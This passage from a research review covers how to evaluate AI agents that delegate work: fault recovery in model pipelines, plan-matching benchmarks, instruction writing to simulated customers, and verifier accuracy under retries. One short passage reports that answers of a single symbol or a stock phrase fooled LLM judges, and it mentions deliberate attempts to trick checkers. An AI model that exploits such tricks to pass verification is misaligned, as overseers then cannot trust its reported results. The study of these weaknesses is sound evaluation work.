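In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked why some systems recover from a fault and others don't. They built a pipeline that solves arithmetic word problems in four steps: extract the facts, set up the calculation, compute, and format the answer. A language model performed every step. These are steps of a calculation, not the four stages of delegation. Each step after the first received only the message from the step before it.

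The researchers ran the same 120 problems on four small open models with their extended reasoning switched off. In the faulty condition, they always corrupted the first message by adding a false intermediate step and a wrong answer. They showed the original problem again to one, two or all three of the later stages. For comparison, they gave each model the whole problem in a single call.

| Model | One direct call | Pipeline, no fault | Pipeline with fault | Share of fault-free accuracy kept | With fault, problem shown to all later steps |
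|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.833 | 0.567 | 0.208 | 0.37 | 0.600 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.817 | 0.692 | 0.200 | 0.29 | 0.575 |
| Phi-4 | 0.775 | 0.833 | 0.192 | 0.23 | 0.583 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.517 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.67 | 0.367 |

When the problem was not shown, the faulty pipelines kept between 0.23 and 0.67 of their fault-free accuracy. Showing the problem again raised accuracy under the fault by 0.23 to 0.39. Llama's 0.67 is weak evidence of resilience because the model solved only a fifth of the problems even without a fault, and its drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence on how much a fault lowers accuracy therefore comes from the other three models.

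Most of the recovery came from the step right after the fault. On Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to that step alone raised accuracy from 0.208 to 0.533. This added about 60 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) to the roughly 920 used per problem. Showing it to the next step as well raised accuracy to 0.600, and including the last step brought no further improvement.

The later steps were using the problem's content, not just benefiting from a longer prompt. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the number of word slots the same. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B scored 0.192, about the same as with no problem shown. Accuracy rose steadily as more words became visible. On Phi-4, accuracy was far lower with the fully blanked prompt than with the readable one, even though the blanked prompt was slightly longer.

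They call the underlying property re-derivability, meaning the extent to which a step can rebuild what it needs from the original problem. A step that receives a wrong message can still work out the right value if it also has the problem; otherwise it must build on the error. The harm a fault does therefore depends on what the later steps can see and do, as well as on the step where it occurs, and the same is true of any ablation loss.

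However, showing the problem again also raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy without the fault, from 0.567 to 0.867, so the strict pipeline was already losing information for that model. The extra benefit under the fault was too small to distinguish from zero. On Phi-4, showing the problem again raised accuracy by 0.39 with the fault but not without it, so the benefit was specific to the fault. In a three-step version of the pipeline, all four models showed a benefit specific to the fault.

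Giving a step the problem isn't enough if the step can't solve it. Phi-4 kept 3% of its fault-free accuracy on a grid-navigation task, and showing the problem to all the later steps raised that to only 6%.

The comparison with one direct call is also an ablation, because it removes the division of work. The strict pipeline scored 0.13 to 0.32 lower than the direct call on three of the four models, and the difference on Phi-4 could have been chance. The three-step version scored roughly the same as the direct call. Splitting these problems up made little difference at best, which is unsurprising because one model can solve them in a single call. The price survey is different because the agent can't complete it without splitting it up.

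Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, a further model call that reviewed the work. When the inspector could see the problem, it raised accuracy under the fault by 0.28 to 0.61 over the strict pipeline. A blind inspector, which couldn't see the problem, changed no results on the two Qwen models. On healthy pipelines, the blind inspector had no measurable effect on the Qwen models and lowered accuracy by 0.19 on Phi-4 and 0.13 on Llama. An experimenter who tested only the blind version might have concluded that these models can't verify work.

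Giving each step all the earlier messages but not the problem didn't help either. The pipelines kept only 0.21 to 0.28 of their fault-free accuracy, since the history contained the fault. Corrupting a message can also have a different effect from removing it. When every step could see the problem, Phi-4 scored 0.825 with the faulty message replaced by meaningless filler of equal length, and 0.583 with the fault left in. Qwen3-14B scored lower with the filler (0.408) than with the fault (0.600).

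Bu and colleagues fixed their statistical plan after seeing the main accuracy curves, and they treat everything except the main recovery result and the blanked-text test as exploratory. They also note that no widely used agent framework is as strict as their pipeline. But hired people often work under similarly strict conditions, because a stranger who takes a job from a website may see only the brief. If the agent's plan for the price survey covers only northern shops, a worker can object only if they know the client's question and not just the list of two shops and ten goods. An agent that hides a job's purpose from its workers, as it might for a dangerous task, also loses the chance for them to correct its plan.

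### How far a fault travels

An early fault can affect more steps in a longer chain. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OrchestraBench* with chains of three to seven arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. A single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent performed every step, so the experiment simulated a team without using separate agents or human workers. The researchers planted one fault near the start and counted how many later steps came out wrong, a number they call the cascade radius.

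Recovery depended heavily on the kind of fault. When a calculation tool failed, the agent did the sum by hand and no error spread at any length. When the instruction was ambiguous, it guessed the intended operation and recovered in 30% of runs in the main test. It never recovered from polluted context, conflicting results or acting too early, and retrying didn't help because the fault was still there on the second attempt.

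| Steps in the chain | Most later steps the fault could spoil | Average spoiled (excluding tool failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 5 | 4.67 |

The average number of spoiled steps grows fivefold, but so does the number of steps that a fault could spoil. The share spoiled stays between 91% and 93%, so the agent was no worse at containing a fault in a long chain than in a short one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the design causes part of the growth, because each step uses the value from the step before it. In the price survey, a wrong plan can affect all twelve shops' prices, while a wrong price from one shop affects only that shop's total and the final comparison.

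A late fault can do more damage than an early one, even in a multi-step pipeline. When Bu and colleagues moved their fault along the pipeline on Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 0.208 with the fault in the first step, 0.200 in the second, 0.325 in the third and 0.017 in the last. A fault in the last step can't spread to other steps, but no later step can correct it.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could stop a fault when told to look for anomalies and correct them. With this instruction and the correct value from the preceding step, it recovered in 67% of the runs with faults other than tool failures. With the instruction alone, it recovered in 8%, no better than an agent without it. The blind inspector in Bu and colleagues' pipeline failed in the same way. A delegating agent that checks its workers' results only against its own brief has the same problem whenever the brief is wrong.

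## Testing decomposition and instruction writing

An agent completes two of its four stages, decomposition and instruction writing, before any worker starts. In the price survey, these stages produce the list of shops and the briefs, which an evaluator can read without paying for any visits. Several recent tests do little more than examine such outputs. Others have workers carry out the tasks and count how many they finish, which costs more and can lead to a different verdict on the same plan.

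### Comparing a plan with a reference

An evaluator can grade a plan by having an expert split up the same task, then matching the agent's subtasks to the expert's. Precision is the share of the agent's subtasks that match one of the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's subtasks that match one of the agent's. Suppose the expert plans visits to twelve shops, the agent plans ten, and nine shops are in both plans. Precision is 9/10, recall is 9/12, and the F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.82.

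Chen and colleagues, who planted faults in chains of arithmetic, also scored plans this way in a separate set of 40 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved twenty problems with two brackets, such as (3 + 5) × (9 − 2), once by planning the steps and once in a single step. The reference plan had three steps, one for each bracket and one to combine them. The model's work contained all of the reference plan's results when it planned and 37% of them when it didn't.

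Most of that gap follows from the set-up. A model that answers in one step has little reason to write out the brackets, and the final answer alone would count as one of the three results. All 40 final answers were correct, so the runs can't show whether planning helps. Chen and colleagues rightly argue that a correct one-step answer still leaves a planner with nothing to delegate or audit, but in this experiment one model did all the sums without delegating any.

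Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded actual delegation in *MS-EVAL*, though only to other models. They wrote reference plans for 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and presenting the results. The plans used helpers for 89 tasks and none for the other 77. Plans with helpers specified when to send them out, which type to use and what each should do. After each run, a language model labelled every helper by function, choosing from 24 labels, and software found the best one-to-one pairing between the agent's helpers and those in the reference plan.

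The comparison clearly exposes poor judgement about when to delegate. GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that didn't need it, while MiniMax-M3 did not delegate on 79.7% of the tasks that did. But a close match did not mean more success. Kimi-K3 gained the most from delegating, though its F1 score was only 34.1%, against 51.1% for GLM-5.3, the best score of the eight models. Kimi-K3 solved 11 more tasks than it did alone, and it was the only model that also saved steps and money.

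Comparing plans with a single reference also penalises workable plans that differ from it, and function labels don't reflect wording. Two briefs for a helper collecting share prices get the same label even when one omits the dates.

### Simulating the plan with ideal workers

Running a plan with simulated workers avoids relying on a single reference and avoids the cost of real work. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simulator. It starts from a finished list of subtasks, with arrows showing which subtask needs which result. The model under test assigns the subtasks to workers and decides which results to pass on and how far to shorten them. The simulator then goes through the subtasks in order.

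1. A subtask starts when its inputs are ready and its worker is free.
2. The worker receives the results that the plan passes on. If the plan forgets a required result, the simulator halves that result's quality.
3. If the worker's notes no longer fit in its memory, the simulator shortens them, which lowers quality further.
4. The quality of the subtask is the geometric mean of the quality of its inputs, less any loss from shortening.

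The simulated workers never make mistakes of their own, so every loss comes from the plan. Suppose a worker must compare northern and southern prices, but the plan passes on only the northern ones. The missing input's quality is halved, so the inputs have quality 1 and 0.5, and the comparison scores √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71. A real worker couldn't make the comparison without the southern prices. Halving is a convenient average penalty, but it is far too lenient for an input the task requires.

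The simulator is most useful for large plans, which would be expensive to run. With 10 subtasks, the nine models omitted fewer than 0.5 transfers per plan on average. With 100 subtasks, the average ranged from 0.07 to 22.7, depending on the model. With 1,000 subtasks, Claude Opus 4.8 passed on only 44% of the results that other workers needed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all of them.

To check the simulator, Ren and colleagues compared its scores with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, where the workers were also models. The correlation was 0.816, and the simulation used 1.3% as many tokens as the real runs. However, the comparison covered only six models, and the correlation ranged from 0.42 to 0.95 when one model at a time was left out. The evidence supports using the simulator only as Ren and colleagues recommend, for initial screening followed by real runs.

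The benchmark tests decisions about who does each subtask and who is told what. Despite its name, it doesn't test how a task is decomposed into subtasks, because that split is a fixed input. If the list of subtasks omitted every southern shop, the simulator could still give a full quality score.

### Supplying the reference plan

Ding and colleagues tested whether a better plan would lead to more finished tasks, which neither a match score nor a simulation shows. They put their reference plan into the prompt of the agent, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and left the rest of the job to it. The F1 score rose from 27.1% to 92.5%, so the agent had read the plan and largely followed it. This rules out one common reason for a failed substitution, which is that the agent ignores the plan.

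Even so, the agent solved about as many tasks as it did when working alone. Ding and colleagues measure this with an index, the delegating agent's success rate divided by the sum of that rate and the solo rate. The index was 49.6%, where 50% means no difference. Converted to ratios, their other indices show that delegation with the reference plan used about 13% fewer steps than solo work on the tasks it solved and cost roughly 3.2 times as much.

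One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues wrote the reference plans so that helpers could work in parallel and long documents would stay out of the main agent's context. Such plans should save time, and they did, but they wouldn't necessarily make a failing task succeed. The agent's briefs, checks or final assembly may also have kept the success rate down.

Measuring a substitution gain also requires a baseline in which the same agent delegates with its own plan on the same tasks, which the solo comparison doesn't provide. Without the reference plan, the agent's index was 48.7% on the 49 tasks where it chose to delegate. The oracle index covers 88 tasks, so the difference between the two indices reflects both the effect of the plan and the change in tasks.

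### Swapping the model that delegates

An experimenter can also keep the workers and replace the model that directs them. In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system whose lead agent can only delegate a subtask or submit the final answer. For each subtask, the lead agent writes an instruction, selects the background the worker will see, and chooses the worker's tools and model. They tested the system on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning.

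The workers ran on Gemini 3 Flash in both arms. The system answered 80.0% of the questions correctly when Gemini 3 Flash was also the lead agent, and 57.0% when the lead was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The difference is 38 questions, far more than chance would explain, so identical workers can produce very different results depending on which model directs them. Even the small model's direction helped in this software, since Gemini 3 Flash working alone in a simpler set-up scored 49.1%.

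However, the swap can't show which of the lead agent's skills caused the 23-point gap, because Qwen3-8B took over every stage at once. It may have chosen poor subtasks, described good ones badly, accepted wrong results or put the answer together poorly. Ruan and colleagues then trained it on about 2,000 records of Gemini 3 Flash delegating, and its accuracy rose to 68.5%. The training doesn't separate the skills either, because the records contained both the subtasks and the instructions. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, so part of its gain may come from the extra attempts.

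Two extra arms would separate the effects of planning and instruction writing. In each, the strong model does one of these tasks and the small model does everything else.

| Arm | Chooses the subtasks | Writes the briefs | Checks and combines | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong lead agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% |
| Small lead agent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% |
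| New: strong planning | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Not measured |
| New: strong writing | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B | Not measured |

Suppose the strong-planning arm scored 72% and the strong-writing arm 60%. Strong planning would then add 15 points and strong writing 3. The remaining 5 points would come from checking, combining, and any benefit that appears only when several jobs improve together. With 165 questions, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so the experiment could detect the planning gain but would need many more questions to confirm the writing gain.

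The experimenter also has to keep decomposition separate from instruction writing. If Gemini 3 Flash is the planner and passes on a full paragraph about each subtask, it has already written much of the brief. The planner should therefore pass on only one short goal for each subtask and a list of the earlier results the subtask depends on. In the strong-writing arm, where Gemini 3 Flash writes briefs from Qwen3-8B's plan, it should see only that goal and those results, so that it can't repair the plan.

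Ruan and colleagues isolated one part of the brief, the background information. On 50 of the questions, they varied only the background that workers received alongside their instruction. Accuracy was 86% with no background, 84% with the lead agent's entire history and 96% with a selection made by the lead agent. The breakdown by difficulty implies 84%, 84% and 92%, so the advantage of a good selection may be as small as four questions. Fifty questions are too few to establish the pattern, but it is plausible, since a worker with no background lacks clues from earlier steps and a worker with the entire history has to search for them.

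### Guiding a customer through a repair

Instruction writing is hardest to avoid when the agent can't do the work itself. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, June 2025) creates this situation with a telephone company's support desk. A customer might report that their mobile data has stopped working. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone. The agent must ask the customer to read the status bar, switch off airplane mode or restart the device, and work out from the replies what to try next.

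The customer is also a language model, GPT-4.1, which controls a simulated phone through 30 software functions. Barres and colleagues combined simple faults into 114 repair tasks and ran each one four times. A program checks the phone's state at the end, so a run fails if the data is still switched off, even if the conversation was polite. The researchers compared three arms.

| Arm | What the agent gets at the start | Who operates the phone | What the agent must do |
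|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The customer's complaint | The simulated customer | Find the fault, give instructions, check the replies |
| No-user | A ticket describing the problem and what counts as solved | The agent | Find the fault and fix it |
| Oracle plan | Every action needed, for both agent and customer | The simulated customer | Give instructions, check the replies |

In the default arm, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks and o4-mini 42%. Removing the customer raised these rates by 18 and 25 percentage points, respectively. Barres and colleagues conclude that guiding a user was a critical bottleneck for both models. Supplying the plan also helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

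In this setting, the oracle-plan arm comes close to isolating instruction writing. The plan is perfect, and there is almost nothing to integrate because the result is just whether the phone works. The remaining failures must come from the agent's instructions, its reading of the replies, or the customer.

Success also depended on the length of the repair, and in the default arm it fell almost to zero when a task needed more than seven actions. Working without a customer raised success by 30 to 40 points on short repairs but by less than 20 on long ones. The agents therefore also failed at long repairs when they operated the phone themselves, and better instructions alone would not have prevented those failures.

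Barres and colleagues also tested a more detailed version of the company's written guide for the agent, which included the workflow for each type of problem. It helped slightly in the default and no-user arms but lowered both models' success in the oracle-plan arm. They suspect, but didn't test, that a second set of directions confuses an agent that already has the exact sequence of actions. For example, the guide might start with checking the SIM card when the plan starts with airplane mode. An arm with the plan and an irrelevant guide of the same length would show whether the conflict or just the extra text lowers success. Whatever the cause, an experimenter who supplies an oracle plan should consider removing the guidance it replaces.

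### What else disappears with the customer

The no-user arm removes several difficulties besides poor instructions, so the 18- and 25-point drops may not be due to poor instructions alone.

The agent no longer has to question the customer to find the problem, because the ticket describes it and states what counts as success. It also doesn't have to verify that the customer really restarted the phone, because it restarts the phone itself and reads the result. The conversation is shorter, so the model has less to keep track of. There is also no worker to make mistakes.

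Two reviewers checked 50 telecom conversations for errors by the simulated customer and found errors in 8 of them (16%). In 3 of the 50 (6%), an error made the task impossible to complete. At that rate, the customer's errors could account for at most about 6 points of GPT-4.1's 18-point drop, and probably fewer, because the agent would have failed some of those tasks anyway. The 6% is a rough estimate because the sample is small, and the true rate of errors that make the task impossible could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%.

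A cleaner test of instructions would keep the customer and change only who writes the messages. The agent would choose the next action, an expert would phrase the request to the customer, and the agent would read the reply as before. Comparing this arm with the default would give the substitution gain for instruction writing. Either the expert would have to write each request live, or a program would have to supply a well-tested wording for each of the 30 phone functions, which is practical here only because the imitation phone offers so few actions.

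Newer models get almost perfect scores on the benchmark. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. An oracle could raise those scores by no more than about one point, so we can no longer use the three arms to find where such models are weak. The 2025 figures are therefore best read as a demonstration of the method.

The new scores are also hard to reconcile with a customer who ruins 6% of the tasks. Either the sample of 50 conversations overstated the problem, or the newer runs used a more reliable customer or corrected tasks. If the customer has improved, some of the rise from 34% to 99% is due to that improvement rather than to better agents.

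### When communication is the whole difficulty

Current models that succeed on the support desk may still communicate poorly under harder conditions. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, asked teams of three agents to defuse a simulated bomb. One agent sees the bomb but can't hear. Another has the manual but can communicate only through hand emoji, and the third can cut the wires but can't see them. All three run on the same model, and no human takes part.

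Seven models lost 771 of 1,512 games, and Li, An and Du assigned each loss a single decisive cause. Communication failures caused about 60% of losses, faulty reasoning 25%, and acting too early or too late 14%. The share due to communication ranged from 30% for Gemini-3.8-Flash, the strongest model, to about 75% for the two weakest. When stronger teams lost, they had usually agreed on a code but got the answer wrong, while the weakest teams often never agreed on what any gesture meant.

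Some of these errors would also spoil a brief for a hired worker. In 67% of the lost games, an agent assumed a teammate could perceive or do something it couldn't, for instance by naming a wire's colour to the agent that can't see. An agent makes the same mistake in the price survey if it tells a worker to use the client's usual definition of a basket but never sends the definition. In 54% of the lost games, an agent left out something a teammate needed to know.

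Li, An and Du also ran a version of the no-user arm. A single GPT-5.6-Luna agent with all the views, the manual and the wire cutters solved 90% of the puzzles, while a team of three solved 41%. The single agent avoids every coordination problem, so this gap, like the one on the support desk, does not isolate the effect of instructions.

The 60% figure does not estimate how often delegation fails because of bad briefs, because the teams had no delegating agent and their handicaps were extreme. Language models decided the cause of each loss, and a human reviewed only the games on which they disagreed. To limit costs, the researchers also switched off extended reasoning in three of the models. Switching it on for one of them, Qwen-3.8-Flash, raised its success rate from 20.4% to 59.7%. Perfect communication would not have won 60% of the lost games either, because a team whose members understood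 one another could still have cut the wrong wire.

### The worker's part in an instruction score

An instruction's success rate depends on the worker who follows it, because workers differ in how well they can make up for a poor instruction. Suppose the agent asks only for "the price of milk". An experienced price collector will probably choose a litre of ordinary milk or call to ask, and the poor instruction will look adequate. A good instruction can also look poor if a careless worker photographs the wrong shelf.

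Chen and colleagues measured this kind of repair in their arithmetic chain, with one model playing every worker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from an ambiguous instruction in about 30% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 20% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 10%. When they presented the same calculation as a loan application, Sonnet 4.6's rate rose to 40%. Opus 4.8, the most capable of the three models, was no better than the others at guessing what an unclear instruction meant. With only 30 runs in each condition, the differences may be partly chance.

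On the support desk, Barres and colleagues gave some simulated customers a personality. The easy customer was a patient 41-year-old office administrator who asks questions, and the hard one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who is confused by technology. The agents generally did better with the administrator. Customers with no personality were as difficult as the librarian or worse, so leaving out a worker's personality doesn't make the worker neutral. Barres and colleagues acknowledge they did not explicitly model the gap between an expert's understanding and a novice's.

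They also designed the customer so that it mostly reacts to what the agent asks and can't plan a repair of its own. This makes the test a better measure of the instructions, because the customer won't make up for a vague one by working out the answer. But it also makes the customer unlike a hired person, who may know more about the job than the agent does.

### Replacing the simulated user with people

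Two recent studies replaced the simulated user with real people. Both used the older τ-bench, in which a customer asks an agent to change an order or a flight. The customer supplies information but does none of the work, so the studies measure how well an agent handles real people, not how well people follow its instructions.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with simulated customers, using the same agent throughout. The simulated customers were more cooperative. They volunteered all the details at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them. The researchers also scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled people. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored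 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent's score depended on its users. On 18 shopping tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. On a larger set of tasks with simulated customers, the agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Changing only the simulated user therefore moved the score by 8.9 points, which is more than some of the gains a stage experiment tries to detect.

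In this study, simulated customers were harder than real people on some tasks and easier on others. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs. Some of this may be chance, since Seshadri and colleagues judged each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

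*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes how closely simulated users behave like people from how useful they are in evaluating agents. Tests of instruction writing that use an overly obliging simulated worker may still rank two agents correctly, which may be all a developer choosing between them needs. But a safety evaluator who wants to know whether an agent could direct a real person needs the actual success rate.

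Few studies seem to have tested model-written instructions by having people carry them out and counting the finished jobs. Factory assembly would be a natural and harmless setting for this, but the earlier work reviewed in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) often scores the text instead of the assembled product. For example, Kelm and colleagues measured how far the wording overlapped with reference text, and Jonek, Gerlach and Manns checked whether the instructions gave the right parts, operations and positions for 50 simulated product variants. Instructions can score well on either measure and still leave a worker unsure how to orient a bracket.

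The assembly paper's own system separates planning from writing. It derives the product's structure from the design file and determines the order of the steps outside the language model, which only writes the text. Giving those texts to real assemblers would test instruction writing with decomposition held fixed.

### Crossing instructions with workers

An experimenter has to vary both the quality of a brief and the skill of the person reading it to separate their effects. The price survey could use the following design.

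1. Take 200 shop visits from an expert's plan, so that decomposition is the same throughout.
2. Have the agent and an expert each write a brief for every visit. Both see the same subtask and the same background.
3. Recruit one group of workers with experience of price surveys and another group without any.
4. Within each group, assign the briefs at random and don't tell the workers who wrote them. Nobody does the same visit twice.
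5. Compare each worker's raw report with a true price list, before the agent has a chance to check or correct anything.

Each visit then happens four times, once for each combination of writer and worker. These invented results show why one group of workers would not be enough.

| Workers | Correct with the agent's brief | Correct with the expert's brief | Gain from the expert's brief |
|---|---|---|---|
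| Skilled | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Unskilled | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

An evaluator who hired only skilled workers would conclude that the agent writes briefs nearly as well as an expert, while one who hired only unskilled workers would find its briefs seriously weak. Each conclusion would be correct for the workers hired. For an inability claim, the result with skilled workers matters more if the people an agent could hire for the dangerous task are skilled, because they would make up for much of what its briefs leave out.

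The difference between the two gains is 0.25. With 200 visits in each combination, its standard error is about 0.06, so the experiment would easily detect it. The 0.05 gain among skilled workers is 1.3 times its own standard error and could be luck. At RentAHuman's median rate of $25, the 800 visits would cost $20,000, plus the fees for the experts. If each worker makes several visits, the results are no longer independent, and the experiment needs more workers to be equally precise.

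In the main comparison, workers should rely on the brief alone, without asking questions, because an agent that answers questions well can make up for a badly written brief. A second round could let workers message whoever wrote their brief and record every exchange. If workers then do as well with the agent's briefs as with the expert's but ask three times as many questions, the agent can direct people as long as it stays available to answer questions.

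## Testing verification and integration

The last two stages, verification and integration, begin when the workers return their results. An experimenter who knows which results are right can test both stages on work that people have already done.

### Two rates for one checker

Suppose a researcher has kept 300 price lists from earlier surveys. A second person visited the same shops on the same days, so the researcher knows that 200 lists are right and 100 contain a mistake. The agent sees one list at a time, with the brief and the photographs, and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts 180 of the correct lists and 10 of the wrong ones, two rates describe its checking:

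- *s*, the share of correct work it accepts, is 180/200 = 0.9.
- *f*, the share of wrong work it accepts, is 10/100 = 0.1.

A single accuracy figure isn't enough to evaluate verification. If only 30% of the returned work is right, an agent that rejects everything makes the correct decision 70% of the time but never delivers an answer.

The wrong lists should contain mistakes that workers actually made, because *f* depends on whose mistakes they are. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how many wrong programs from 17 models passed a fixed set of tests. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models apparently make subtler mistakes, so an agent that catches a careless worker's errors may still miss a skilled worker's.

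### How often current checkers err

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check other agents' work. Each model saw a task as a worker would see it and wrote a checker for it. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions to 222 tasks, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to fool the checker. The tasks involved software and simulated environments, and no hired people took part.

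Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong work than at accepting correct work. Depending on the model, they accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions (*s*) and 4% to 21% of invalid ones (*f*). GPT-6-astra did best overall, with *s* = 0.67 and *f* = 0.05. The gap between *s* and *f* also depended on the software around the model. For GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 53 to 26 percentage points when the model ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, instead of the software the researchers used for all models.

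Checkers that rejected everything caused most of the false rejections, accounting for 88% to 96% of them in the detailed records for nine models. In one banking task, GPT-6-astra's checker contained a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless database query. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the checker rejected all nine. The model had tested its checker beforehand, but its test example also omitted the query, and no complete correct solution passed the checker during testing.

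A delegating agent whose checker rejects correct work would send good results back to its workers indefinitely. A simple precaution is to test the checker on a result known to be correct before delegating any work. Experimenters need the same precaution. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official checkers were faulty, and in 35 of those tasks the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

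Language models that judge answers directly tend to err toward accepting wrong answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, in a test where researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting good ones.

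People can also fool a judge on purpose. According to the same review, answers containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase got past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average, and past OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time. A worker paid on acceptance has a reason to look for such tricks, so a value of *f* measured on honest mistakes may be too low.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models check answers from themselves, from other models in the same family and from models in other families. Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from checking those of another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. An agent that delegates to copies of itself will therefore probably gain little from checking their work. The study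 didn't include human workers, so it doesn't show whether models catch people's mistakes as easily as those of another model family.

### Sending rejected work back

An agent that rejects a result can ask for another attempt. Let *p* be the probability that a worker's result is right, and suppose for now that every attempt is independent and there is no limit on attempts. With *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, each attempt has three possible outcomes:

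- The result is right and the agent accepts it, with probability *ps* = 0.27.
- The result is wrong and the agent accepts it, with probability (1 − *p*)*f* = 0.07.
- The agent rejects the result and the process starts again, with probability 0.66.

Let *x* be the probability that the result the agent finally accepts is right. Either that happens on this attempt, or the agent rejects the result and is back where it started:

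*x* = *ps* + (1 − *ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*)*x*

Solving for *x* gives

*x* = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

Retries therefore raise success from 0.27 to 0.79, although neither the worker nor the checker has improved. They can't raise it further because about one in five accepted results is wrong, and the agent never rechecks accepted results.

If the agent is limited to *n* attempts, Iyengar's formula multiplies *x* by the probability that the agent accepts one of them, which here is 1 − 0.66ⁿ. With a perfect checker (*s* = 1 and *f* = 0), the agent succeeds whenever at least one attempt is right, so its probability of success is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

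| Attempts allowed | Accepts a right result | Accepts a wrong result | Accepts nothing | Success with a perfect checker | Substitution gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

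The gain from a perfect checker is seven times as large with unlimited attempts as with one, though the agent's checking is the same in every row. A substitution gain for verification therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the number of attempts.

With a single attempt, checking can only lower the share of tasks that end in a right answer. The agent would deliver a right result 30% of the time if it accepted every result, and checking reduces this to 27%. Iyengar found the same effect in recorded software repair attempts by a single coding agent. When a model judged one patch per task, success fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some good patches and there was no other attempt to use. Checking may still be worthwhile if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

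With unlimited attempts, rejecting good work costs money but does little harm to the final result. If the agent in the example accepted all correct work but still accepted a tenth of the wrong work, success would rise only from 0.79 to 0.81. If it accepted no wrong work but still rejected a tenth of the correct work, success would reach 1. The formula shows why when we divide the top and bottom by *s*:

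*x* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*/*s*)

Only the ratio *f*/*s* matters, so a checker that rejects a lot of good work can still do better than one that accepts more of it. The following table applies the measured rates to a worker with *p* = 0.3. It is only illustrative, because the rates come from different tasks, where the workers were not right 30% of the time.

| Checker | *s* | *f* | One attempt | No limit |
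|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Programs by GPT-6-astra (Yin and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| A model judging mathematics (*Checking the Checkers*) | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (*Checking the Checkers*) | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

AceMath-7B-RM ranks last of the four with one attempt but first with unlimited attempts. The 0.84 for GPT-6-astra is too optimistic, because more attempts don't help on a task where the checker rejects every solution.

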